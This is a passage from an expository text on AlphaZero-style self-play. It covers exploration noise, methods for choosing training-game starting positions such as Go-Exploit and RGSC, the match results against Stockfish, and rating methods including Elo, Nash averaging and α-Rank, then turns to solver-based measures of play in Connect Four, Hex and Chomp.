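AlphaZero's values are roughly 10 divided by the typical number of legal moves, about 35 in chess, 80 in shogi and 250 in Go. The statistics of the Dirichlet distribution show why this scaling makes sense. With k legal moves, the average sum of the squares of η(a) is (α + 1)/(αk + 1). One divided by this number gives a rough count of the moves that share the noise:

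moves sharing the noise ≈ (αk + 1)/(α + 1)

AlphaZero's exploration noise is spread over about 9 moves in chess, 11 in shogi and 8 in Go. If Go used the chess Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, the noise would be spread over about 58 moves, and few of them would receive enough for the search to try them.

Weiner, Montañez and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, began by studying α in an artificial game where a player searches a tree of random choices for rare rewards at a fixed depth. As the number of choices per position grew, the best α became smaller and the range of good values narrowed. This supports AlphaZero's use of a smaller α in games with more legal moves, although the artificial game has no network to guide the search.

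They then trained AlphaZero on Connect Four with ten values of α from 0.01 to 100, using ten networks for each value and 40 simulations per move. In a tournament between all the networks, those trained with the best values won about 45% of their games, compared with 32% for those trained with α = 100, which makes the noise almost uniform. Values around 1 did well. The rule of setting α to 10 divided by the number of moves gives a similar value, 1.4, for Connect Four's seven columns.

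Weiner and colleagues caution that more tests are needed to establish whether the tournament results are statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, they trained ten networks for four times as long, five with α = 0.7 and five with α = 100. The α = 0.7 networks won 45% of their games against the α = 100 networks, drew 43% and lost 12%, a lead of about 120 Elo points. With only five networks on each side, some of this lead could still come from the random seeds.

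### Tuning while training

Each new combination of settings normally needs its own training run, which for AlphaZero means a new set of self-play games. *Population-based training* instead adjusts settings during training. Several learners train in parallel with different settings. At intervals, the weaker ones copy the weights and settings of stronger ones, then change the copied settings slightly. This can replace a learning rate that works early with a lower one later, without a schedule fixed in advance.

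*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) compares population based training with random search in several areas, using populations of 30 learners for tasks in the video game *StarCraft II* and 80 for Atari games. That many complete AlphaZero runs would take a great deal of computation, most of it for self-play. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) applies the method to AlphaZero.

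The method also changes what belongs in Θ, because the experimenter now fixes only the learning rate's starting values and the rules for copying and changing it. In Li and Wellman's notation, the learning rate in use at each moment becomes an internal part of M. The whole population counts as one run, so a fair measure of the computation used has to include all its members.

### Where training games start

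Go-Exploit starts some training games from an archive of positions taken from earlier games or search trees. Trudeau and Bowling attribute its faster learning partly to the wider coverage of positions described earlier. They also say that varied starting positions reduce the need for random moves later on, so the rest of each game can be stronger.

Starting games partway through also provides more independent value targets. All positions in a game share one result z, so 80 positions from a single game provide only one independent outcome. If games start halfway through and last 40 moves, 80 positions provide two. In Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero, as measured by direct matches and by matches against a common opponent. Trudeau and Bowling also found its choice of starting positions more effective than KataGo's.

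Go-Exploit picks positions from its archive with equal probability, including many that the network already handles well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, concentrate on positions where the program misjudged the game. For position t of a game that ends at position T, they calculate

R = [(V_t − z)² + … + (V_T − z)²] / (T − t)

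V_i is the search's value for the move played at position i, and z is the result. If the search kept rating its moves at +0.5 and the player lost (z = −1), each squared term would be (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25. R, which Tsai and colleagues call "regret", measures evaluation errors rather than regret in the game-theoretic sense.

After each game, an added part of the network ranks all positions in the game and its search trees, and the highest-ranked one can enter a store of 100 positions. Half of the later games start from a position in this store. The probability of choosing a position is proportional to R¹⁰, where R is the position's regret, so a position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to be chosen. When the program replays a position and evaluates it more accurately, the position's regret falls and other positions replace it.

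Tsai and colleagues compared their method, RGSC, with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit in three games. All three learners used the same small network, learning rate and number of training positions, with 200 simulations per move. They computed ratings from matches against a half-trained AlphaZero, and win rates from matches against established programs: KataGo in Go, an alpha-beta search program in Othello and MoHex in Hex.

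| | 9 × 9 Go | 10 × 10 Othello | 11 × 11 Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Exploit's rating compared with AlphaZero | −20 | +20 | −38 |
| RGSC's rating compared with AlphaZero | +76 | +70 | +84 |
| AlphaZero's win rate | 45.5% | 51.7% | 83.6% |
| Go-Exploit's win rate | 49.5% | 52.9% | 89.2% |
| RGSC's win rate | 53.6% | 57.8% | 91.1% |

RGSC came first on both measures in every game. In Go and Hex, Go-Exploit's position depended on the opponent, since it had a lower rating than AlphaZero but won more games against the outside programs. According to Tsai and colleagues, Go-Exploit's early lead shrank as training went on, perhaps because the remaining weaknesses became too rare to find by picking positions at random.

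A second experiment started from a strong 9 × 9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. After 40 more rounds of training, the network won 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero, 69.2% with Go-Exploit and 78.2% with RGSC. A network can therefore stop improving because of the positions its self-play games start from, even when its architecture could support better play.

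Tsai and colleagues also report that the average regret of stored positions in Go fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left. Part of this decline would occur without any learning, because the store selects positions after games with unusually large errors, and a repeat of such a game will often produce smaller errors by chance. The match results are better evidence that the method works.

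### New procedures, variants and fair tuning

If RGSC started none of its games from stored positions, it would play ordinary AlphaZero games. One can therefore describe it as a new training procedure or as AlphaZero with an added setting, the share of games started from stored positions, which is zero in the original. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test can also be described as part of the procedure or as a setting. Wang and colleagues treated it as one of their 12 settings, with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%. Li and Wellman's definition allows either description in both cases.

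A comparison can treat variants of AlphaZero as separate entries, each with its own score, or as settings of one procedure. In the second case, somebody has to choose among the settings, and the computation used to make that choice is part of the procedure's total computation. A result for "AlphaZero" with the best of 81 settings measures something different from a result with the defaults.

Tuning one procedure more than another can make it look stronger when it isn't. Suppose two procedures have the same average rating, and each one's rating varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 50 Elo points. An experimenter runs the first procedure once, then tries the second with five settings that make no real difference and reports the best result. On average, the second procedure will appear 58 points stronger, or 98 points stronger if the experimenter tries 25 settings. Running the chosen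 setting again with new seeds removes this advantage, because the new runs played no part in the choice.

Real gains from tuning do not disappear in this way, and they can be just as misleading if only one method gets them. Developers often tune a new method carefully but leave the older one with settings from another game or a smaller network. Giving both methods the same settings, as Tsai and colleagues did, prevents one from simply using a better learning rate. But the shared settings may suit one method more than the other, and RGSC has settings that plain AlphaZero lacks, such as the size of its store.

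Procedures trained on equal amounts of data can also differ in how much computation they use. Each round of RGSC took 25% longer than a round of AlphaZero with the small network, but about 3% longer with the larger one. Researchers who compare procedures, as Li and Wellman do with bargaining games, therefore have to decide what to hold equal. One reasonable rule is to give every procedure the same total computation, including the runs used to choose its settings, and to judge it only on new runs with the chosen settings.

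## Match results and ratings

DeepMind demonstrated AlphaZero's strength mainly through matches against the best existing programs. Silver and colleagues reported three matches of 100 games each in a December 2017 preprint, then new matches under different conditions, including 1,000 games of chess, in *Science* a year later.

| Game | Opponent | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
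| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and Elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion. In Go, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the one trained for 40.

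### From scores to Elo points

The Elo scale converts match scores into rating differences. If players i and j have the ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of player i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so one can add the same number to everyone's rating without changing any prediction. Solving the formula for the difference gives the lead that corresponds to a score s:

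lead = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

In Go, AlphaZero's 61% score corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 · log₁₀(0.61/0.39) ≈ 78 points. In chess, it scored (155 + 839/2)/1,000 = 57.45% in the *Science* match, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner, but its lead was small because 84% of the games were draws. Winning all 161 would have raised the lead to only 56 points.

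Ratings usually come from many matches, with an update after each game. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, write the update as

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

where K is typically 16 or 32. With K = 16, a player with an expected score of 0.61 gains 6.2 points for a win and loses 9.8 for a loss. If it really wins 61% of the time, its gains and losses cancel on average and its rating stays where it is.

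AlphaZero's 64% score in the preprint's chess match corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, about twice its lead in *Science*. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the games were independent, the 95% range is roughly 70 to 130 points for the preprint and 44 to 60 for *Science*. The new match conditions may have reduced the lead, but the two AlphaZero networks probably came from different training runs.

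### Objections to the preprint's conditions

Critics argued that the conditions of the preprint's chess match put Stockfish at a disadvantage. The *Science* matches resolved most of their objections.

| Condition | Preprint | *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute for every move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish version | 2016 champion | 2016 champion; extra match against a version from January 2018 |
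| Stockfish's opening book | None | None; extra match with a strong book |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of hash memory | 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

Stockfish can vary how long it searches for each move, which is useless when every move gets exactly one minute. In the *Science* matches, it could use less time on easy moves and more on difficult ones.

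The Stockfish that AlphaZero faced in the preprint was about a year old. On Computer Chess Index (2026), an enthusiast's rating list, the next version is rated 51, 10 and 88 points higher at three different time limits. Improvements of that size could have erased much of AlphaZero's lead, so the objection to using the older version was serious. For the *Science* paper, AlphaZero also played a development version from 13 January 2018, less than three weeks before the next version was released, and won by a large margin.

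Chess programs often use a book of stored opening moves, which saves time and avoids early mistakes. AlphaZero won an extra match against a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book.

**Memory.** Stockfish stores positions it has already evaluated in a *hash table* to avoid searching them again. At the preprint's speed of 70 million positions per second, it searches over 4 billion positions in a minute, far more than a 1 GB table can hold. The memory settings for the *Science* paper are in its supplement.

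The objection about hardware is the hardest to settle, because there is no obvious way to equate the two programs' hardware. AlphaZero ran on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish cannot use. Silver and colleagues gave each program the hardware it was designed for, and they report that one of these TPUs is roughly as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time. They also let AlphaZero play with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which amounts to running it on hardware a tenth as fast, and it still won. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time. The choice of hardware therefore affected the size of AlphaZero's lead in chess, but probably not who won.

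AlphaZero's success against Stockfish also held across a range of openings. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues report another 1,200 games, 100 from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. It won more games than it lost overall from every opening, but as Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence it won only 3 and lost 7.

### Stockfish and self-play programs in 2026

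AlphaZero never entered the public computer tournaments. The closest substitute, Leela Chess Zero, has won other tournaments that Stockfish also entered, but Stockfish has won the last 12 seasons of the TCEC. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the final of Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Leela had finished second in the previous six seasons but did not reach that final. In the Season 28 final, Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses.

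Part of Stockfish's knowledge now comes from self-play, so these results do not mean that programs with hand-written chess knowledge have overtaken self-play. The Stockfish of 2016 evaluated positions with rules that experts had written and tuned. The current one uses a neural network, and according to the Stockfish team's release notes for version 19, its developers used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate the hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish still searches in the traditional way, with an efficient form of minimax.

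Stockfish has become much stronger since its match with AlphaZero. At the longest time limit on the Computer Chess Index, version 18 is rated 356 points above version 8, the 2016 champion, which corresponds to an expected score of 89%. AlphaZero's lead over version 8 was about 52 points. The two leads cannot be compared reliably, because the index uses games of a few minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, while AlphaZero's results come from long games on special hardware. Still, the gap is so large that the 2018 AlphaZero would be unlikely to beat a current Stockfish.

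### What a single rating leaves out

Very different results can give the same rating. Stockfish scored 57.5% against Leela in TCEC Season 28, almost exactly AlphaZero's score against Stockfish in *Science*. But AlphaZero lost only 0.6% of its games, while Stockfish lost 21% of its games against Leela. Part of this difference comes from the TCEC's use of many unbalanced openings, which make losses more common for both sides.

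A single rating also combines the two policies in a profile. In the preprint's chess match, AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 as White, a lead of 191 rating points. As Black it won 3 and drew 47, a lead of 21. The combined lead of 100 is therefore a poor guide to the Black policy alone. In shogi, where Black moves first, AlphaZero won 98.2% of its *Science* games as Black and about 84% as White.

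Chess programmers now often count *game pairs* as well, in which two programs play the same opening twice and switch colours. According to its release notes, Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, which corresponds to a score of 56%. The notes also say that it wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses, which makes the improvement easier to see when most games are drawn.

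### Cycles

Elo also assumes that playing strength is *transitive*, so that rating leads add up. Suppose instead that three players get the following scores, each shown for the player in the row:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 80% | 20% |
| **B** | 20% | – | 80% |
| **C** | 80% | 20% | – |

Each player scores 50% overall, so all three have the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts an even match for every pair, although one player in each pair wins 80% of the points. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that when every pair has played equally often, the fitted ratings reproduce each player's total score and do not depend on which opponents the points came from.

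Copies of a player can distort ratings further. Suppose B′, an exact copy of B, joins the group and scores 50% against B. A now easily beats two opponents, and C loses to two. The fitted ratings put A 106 points ahead of C and predict that A will score 65% against C, but A actually scores 20%. A rating list with many versions of the same program can easily have this problem.

Real programs can form cycles too. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues found one among the Go programs whose results DeepMind had published with the original AlphaGo. Balduzzi and colleagues then fitted Elo ratings to eight of these programs and checked the ratings' predictions for the three in the cycle. The three are the conventional Go program Zen and two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one with only the value network and one with only the policy network.

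| Pairing | Actual score | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column shows an extension that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, in which each player has two additional numbers, x and y. The prediction then depends on

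r_i − r_j + (x_i · y_j − y_i · x_j)

instead of r_i − r_j alone. The added part can describe a cycle. If three players have equal ratings and (x, y) places them at equal distances around a circle, each player has the same advantage over the next. The extension predicts all three winners correctly, but it also has more numbers to fit to the same results. Zen's 60% is the closest of the three scores, so the cycle depends on the least decisive result.

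### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose *Nash averaging*, which gives more weight to results against some opponents than others. It first converts each score p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that an even score becomes 0. It then treats the table of results as a zero-sum game in which two people each choose a player or a random mixture of players. The probabilities in a Nash equilibrium of this game become the weights, and a player's rating is its weighted average log-odds against the group. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

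In the cycle above, A, B and C each get a weight of 1/3, and all ratings are 0. If B′, a copy of B, joins, B and B′ get 1/6 each, and the ratings stay at 0. Adding copies therefore does not change the ratings.

Nash averaging can disagree with Elo even without a cycle. Suppose D scores 55% against both E and F, while E scores 95% against F. E has the highest average score, 70%, and the highest Elo rating. But D beats both E and F, so Nash averaging puts all its weight on D. E and F then have the same rating, because only their results against D count and each scores 45%. Elo suits someone who wants to do well on average against this group, but Nash averaging is more useful if opponents are expected to choose the player who is hardest to beat.

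The weights can also change suddenly. In an example equivalent to one from Balduzzi and colleagues, X scores about 82% against Y, Y scores about 82% against Z, and X scores 49.5% against Z. X and Z each have almost half the weight, and all three ratings are 0. If X's score against Z rises to 50.5%, all the weight moves to X, and Y's rating drops to the log-odds of an 18% score. Reliably telling 49.5% from 50.5% takes about 10,000 games, so Nash averages for closely matched players can depend on chance.

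Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as the group of players it receives. A weakness that no player in the group can exploit does not affect the ratings. The method also takes the choice of weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to care about particular opponents.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes several newer alternatives. Some treat the results as votes and apply methods from voting theory. Others, such as Soft Condorcet Optimization, update a ranking as new results arrive. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a direct vote, as D does in the example above. No candidate in a cycle beats all the others in it, so no ranking of A, B and C can agree with all three of their matches.

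### Ranking 56 checkpoints with α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, use an idea from evolutionary biology to rank players. Imagine a population of m individuals, all of which use the same player, for instance the same AlphaZero checkpoint. Now and then one individual switches to another player chosen at random. The others may copy it, and they are more likely to do so if it gets better results. Eventually either everyone uses the new player or it disappears. If Δ is the new player's advantage over the old one, it takes over with probability

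(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

The setting α determines how strongly results affect copying. For m = 50 and no advantage, the probability is 1/50, or 2%. It rises to 9.6% if αΔ = 0.1 and falls to 0.07% if αΔ = −0.1. The process repeats indefinitely, and a player's α-Rank score is the share of time the population uses it.

The ranking uses a high α, at which a weaker player almost never takes over, so the scores depend mainly on who beats whom rather than on the margin. Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. Its equilibrium gives the three moves probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each a score of 1/3 because each beats one move and loses to another.

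"α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" ranks 56 checkpoints from one AlphaZero chess training run, using the win rates between every pair. The last checkpoint, taken 99.4% of the way through training, came first with a score of 0.39, and one from 93.9% came second with 0.22. A checkpoint from 86.4% came fifth, ahead of later ones from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

A player that beats all the others should get almost the whole score, as the full version of AlphaGo did when Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked seven AlphaGo versions. The last chess checkpoint's 0.39 therefore suggests that at least one earlier checkpoint matched or beat it in head-to-head play. This fits the uneven progress that ELF OpenGo's developers saw in Go. But neighbouring checkpoints are often so close in strength that a few games can decide which one counts as the winner, so the exact order is less reliable than the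 general trend.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also calculated Nash weights for the same checkpoints, and they repeated both calculations for each stage of training, using only the checkpoints available by then. Both methods gave weight only to recent checkpoints, which confirms that AlphaZero generally improved. The two methods divided the weight differently, and some checkpoints ranked higher under one than the other. Omidshafiei and colleagues plot these differences but do not discuss individual cases. Some older checkpoints lost their weight and later regained it, in a few cases more than once. This can happen when a new checkpoint beats those that had beaten an older one but does not beat the older one itself.

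Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle only when they included Zen, a different kind of program from the seven AlphaGo versions. Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so comparing them only with each other may miss cycles that would appear if other programs were included.

### Why cycles may be rarer near the top

How common cycles are may depend on the players' skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many popular games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at that level. Very few policies are near-perfect and very few lose to everyone, but many are mediocre, and these often beat each other in cycles.

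"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" first proves that extremely long cycles exist. Suppose the players in a game can use their early moves to exchange code numbers without deciding the result. Then, for each code number, one can write a policy that reads the opponent's number, looks up in a fixed table who should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle through all the policies. In tic-tac-toe this works for 47 policies. On a full Go board, each player can encode over 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half, and either player can still lose by resigning, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies.

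No sensible player would use such policies, since many of them lose on purpose. As Czarnecki and colleagues say, the proof does not establish the spinning-top shape. To test for the shape, they created about 1,000 players for each of several small games, using search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They then divided the players into groups. The first group contains the players with positive weight in an equilibrium. They removed those players, found an equilibrium among the rest to get the second group, and so on. If a player D beats A, B and C from the cycle above, D forms the first group and the other three form the second. A large group indicates that many players cannot be ranked in a simple order.

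In games that people play for fun, such as Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board, the groups were largest at medium strength and smaller at low and high strength. The strongest groups in 3 × 3 Go still had more than one member. In Blotto, a game from game theory in which players divide troops between battlefields, the groups kept growing as strength increased.

Later work found the same shape in full-sized games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) groups chess results by the players' Elo ratings and finds the shape with two measures of strength. *JiangJun* (2023) analyzes more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform and finds the most cycling at medium ratings. The chess analysis treats each range of ratings as a single player, so it may miss cycles between different styles within a range.

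Czarnecki and colleagues also used their collections of players to simulate learning. The learner started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with a player that beat the whole population on average. To make the task hard, they always chose the weakest such player. Small populations cycled, but in most spinning-top games, populations above a certain size reached the strongest player.

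AlphaZero trains only against its current network, which is like using a very small population, yet it improves. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that tree search and a suitable network architecture help a learner start higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in. This would explain AlphaZero's success, and having fewer cycles would also make Elo more reliable for strong players. But the evidence comes from ordinary opponents and sampled programs, so it does not rule out a specially trained opponent that beats a highly rated player. None of these ratings measures how far a player is from perfect play.

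## Comparison with perfect play in solved games

In some games, a program called a *solver* can calculate the minimax value of any position, which gives an absolute standard that match ratings lack. A move is then a mistake if it lowers the result the player could get with perfect play, for instance by turning a win into a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applies this test to human chess games, using positions with few enough pieces to have been solved.

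Solvers exist for Connect Four, which has about 4.5 trillion positions, and for Hex on a 7 × 7 board, which has about 10^22. For chess, *endgame tablebases* list the outcome of every position with up to seven pieces. A widely used Connect Four solver calculates how many moves remain as well as the outcome, so it can rank a quick win above a slow one, while the Hex solver MoHex only distinguishes wins from losses.

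### Values, moves and results

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, use solvers to compare AlphaZero with a simpler learner on three measures. Let V\*(s) be the minimax value of position s for the player to move, V(s) the learner's estimate, and f(s, a) the position after move a.

- **Value error** is the average of |V\*(s) − V(s)| over a set of test positions.
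- **Policy regret** is the average of V\*(s) − [−V\*(f(s, a))], where a is the move the player chooses. It is 0 if the player never makes a mistake in the test positions.
- **Error rate** is the share of games against a perfect opponent in which the player gets a worse result than perfect play would have given from the same opening.

Policy regret assumes perfect play after the move, whereas game-theoretic regret compares a policy with the best response to a particular opponent.

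A player can have wrong values and still choose the right moves. In the game in which players take one or two stones and the last stone wins, a player facing five stones should take two and leave three. Suppose a network gives the following values, each for the opponent, who moves next:

| Move | Stones left | True value | Network's value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 4 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
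| Take two | 3 | −1 | +0.1 | 1.1 |

The network gives the opponent a value of 0.1 if the player takes two and 0.5 after the other move. Both values put the opponent ahead, although taking two actually wins. A player who looks one move ahead still takes two, because it leaves the opponent with the lower value. The value error over these two positions is 0.8, and the regret is 0. Boige and colleagues point out that adding a constant to perfect values would also leave the choice of move unchanged.

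A player who looks one move ahead and relies on the network's values chooses a wrong move only if the network rates a worse position as equal to or better than the best one available. The network's errors on those two positions must then add up to at least the difference between their true values. This difference is at least 1 when the possible results are −1, 0 and +1, so the player plays perfectly if every error is below 0.5. A low average error doesn't guarantee perfect play, because a few errors can still be large.

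The contradictions between moves and values described earlier show the same combination in trained networks. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) checked AlphaZero's values in every legal tic-tac-toe position. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

Grupen and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the training loss, which has separate terms for the two outputs and none that makes them agree. Their modified method, VISA-VIS, sometimes chooses self-play moves by comparing the network's values for the positions one move ahead, so that wrong values affect play. It also adds rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped versions of positions to the training data, choosing the version whose value differs most from the original's. Across the games they tested, the method reduced the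 average value error by up to 55%.

### A simpler learner without tree search

The simpler learner in Boige and colleagues' study is *approximate value iteration*, or AVI. It has no policy network and uses no tree search during training. For each position it meets in self-play, it calculates the target

y(s) = max over legal moves a of [R(s, a) − γ · V(f(s, a))]

R is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor that can give later results less weight. Training reduces the squared error (V(s) − y(s))². With exact values and a table entry for every position, this would be the minimax calculation. AVI replaces the table with a network and updates only the positions that occur in its games. In most experiments, AVI played the move with the best value 70% of the time and a random move 30% of the time.

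AlphaZero's value target is the final result of the game, which later mistakes can change. Suppose both players in the stones game choose the wrong move 15% of the time, and choose at random when both moves lose. A player facing four stones can force a win but wins only about 81% of the time, so the average result is 0.62. AVI's target for the same position is +1 as soon as its network correctly values a pile of three stones at −1, because AVI uses the value of the best move only. This may explain part of the difference between the two learners' values.

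AVI's targets depend on its own estimates, so an error in one position can spread to others. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long known that this kind of learning can become unstable when combined with a neural network and data from exploratory moves.

For Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, Boige and colleagues gave AVI and AlphaZero the same network, except that AlphaZero's also had an output for move probabilities. Both learners collected the same number of training positions and made 2.4 million updates. Boige and colleagues ran AVI with 20 seeds and AlphaZero with five seeds for each of five search budgets, from 32 to 512 simulations per move.

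| | Connect Four | 7 × 7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| AVI's value error | Lower than AlphaZero's at every budget | Lower than AlphaZero's at every budget |
| AVI's policy regret and error rate | Close to those of the best AlphaZero versions | Lower than AlphaZero's at every budget |
| AVI's score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |
| AVI's network evaluations per move | At most 7 | At most 49 |

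The match scores range from −1 to +1, with 95% confidence intervals based on five pairs of networks. Looking only one move ahead, AVI scored 45.5% of the points in Connect Four and won 69% of the games in Hex, which has no draws.

None of the 20 AVI runs became unstable in either game. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may help, though they have not tested this explanation. If the network overestimates a position for one player, the minus sign in the target makes this an underestimate one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel instead of building up.

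AlphaZero's search had a lower error rate in both games, at every search budget tested, when it kept its own move probabilities but took its values from AVI. In Connect Four, AVI's values also gave better results in a minimax search that used no move probabilities. AVI's lower value error therefore led to better moves and did not come merely from a different scale for the values.

The boards could favour one learner, so Boige and colleagues repeated the comparison on artificial games with no board. A program builds each game from the starting position down. It gives one successor of each position the negative of that position's value and draws the others from values that cannot make the position better, so every minimax value is known in advance. AVI had lower value errors than AlphaZero in deep, balanced and wide trees. The difference in move quality was smaller in deep trees with two moves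 per position, where AlphaZero's search could make up for inaccurate values.

### Larger boards and unequal computation

Othello and 9 × 9 Go have no practical solver for such tests, so Boige and colleagues used MiniZero, a published AlphaZero implementation, as the opponent, with 200 simulations per move. AVI improved steadily but remained weaker than MiniZero in direct play. When they put AVI's values into MiniZero's search and kept MiniZero's move probabilities, the combination beat the original MiniZero in both games. The combination would take longer per move because it evaluates two networks, and the experiment tests the values rather than a practical player.

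AVI's strong results therefore come from small games. The two methods trained on equal numbers of positions but used different amounts of computation. In Connect Four, AVI trained for about two hours, while AlphaZero took from three hours to two days, depending on its search budget and the machine. AVI's shorter training time makes its results more impressive, but the comparison doesn't show how AlphaZero would do if it searched less and used the time saved to play more games.

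Tuning may also have affected the comparison. AlphaZero's best exploration constant, 3, and AVI's best share of random moves were both the highest values Boige and colleagues tried, so higher ones might have worked better. To check their AlphaZero, they compared it with an independent implementation for Connect Four and found similar performance.

The study did not include chess or full-size Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, another learner that picks the move with the highest predicted value. It learned ko, territory and other basic ideas of Go from self-play alone. Nobody can measure its value error as Boige and colleagues did in Connect Four, because full-size Go has no solver.

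### Connect Four and Chomp move by move

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Kong, Ram and Yu used solvers to find the mistakes in individual self-play games. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, which is played on a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it and everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

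On square Chomp boards, the first player has a simple winning strategy. The player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. AlphaZero followed this strategy in the example games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards. On 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, which lack this symmetry, its first move was a mistake in all 60 games on each board.

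Kong, Ram and Yu then added solver supervision. For positions with a known best move, an extra term in the loss rewarded the network for giving that move a high probability. The search and the value targets stayed the same.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games without a mistake** | | | |
| AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| With solver supervision | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
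| **Best moves in these games** | | | |
| AlphaZero | 79% | 61% | 47% |
| With solver supervision | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **Best moves in random positions** | | | |
| AlphaZero | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| With solver supervision | 77% | 100% | 83% |

Supervision corrected most of the program's play in Chomp. On the 10 × 11 board, it made no mistakes in complete games from the starting position but still chose wrong moves in 6 of 35 random positions. In Connect Four, supervision mainly delayed the first mistake, on average from about the second move to the sixth.

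The same network played Chomp much better with solver supervision, so its design was probably not the main obstacle. The usual training signal may have been too weak. In Connect Four, AlphaZero's games included 814 positions that were lost for the player to move. In 117 of these (14%), that player won because the opponent made a mistake. Training on such results pushes the network's value estimates for those positions in the wrong direction. Solver supervision is useful for diagnosis, but it cannot replace self-play in an unsolved game because it requires the answers in advance.

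The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so the Connect Four figures count a move as a mistake even if it only wins more slowly than necessary. But many of the mistakes changed the result under perfect play. In an example game, AlphaZero opened in the sixth column instead of the centre, which turned a forced win into a forced loss.

Training was also short, with 14,000 self-play games in Connect Four and 7,000 on each Chomp board. At the usual game length, the Connect Four games contain about 500,000 positions, while Boige and colleagues' learners trained on about 150 million. The results therefore describe AlphaZero after little training, and with only three seeds.

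### Why Nim is difficult

In an *impartial game*, both players have the same moves in every position, unlike in chess, where each player has their own pieces. Chomp is one example, and the simplest is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Suppose every heap contains one counter. Each move then removes one heap, so the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd and loses if it is even. If one more heap may be hidden, the visible heaps give no information about who will win. A partly covered chessboard usually still gives some indication of who is ahead, so a network that recognises common patterns can make approximate judgements in chess, but it needs the exact count in the heap game.

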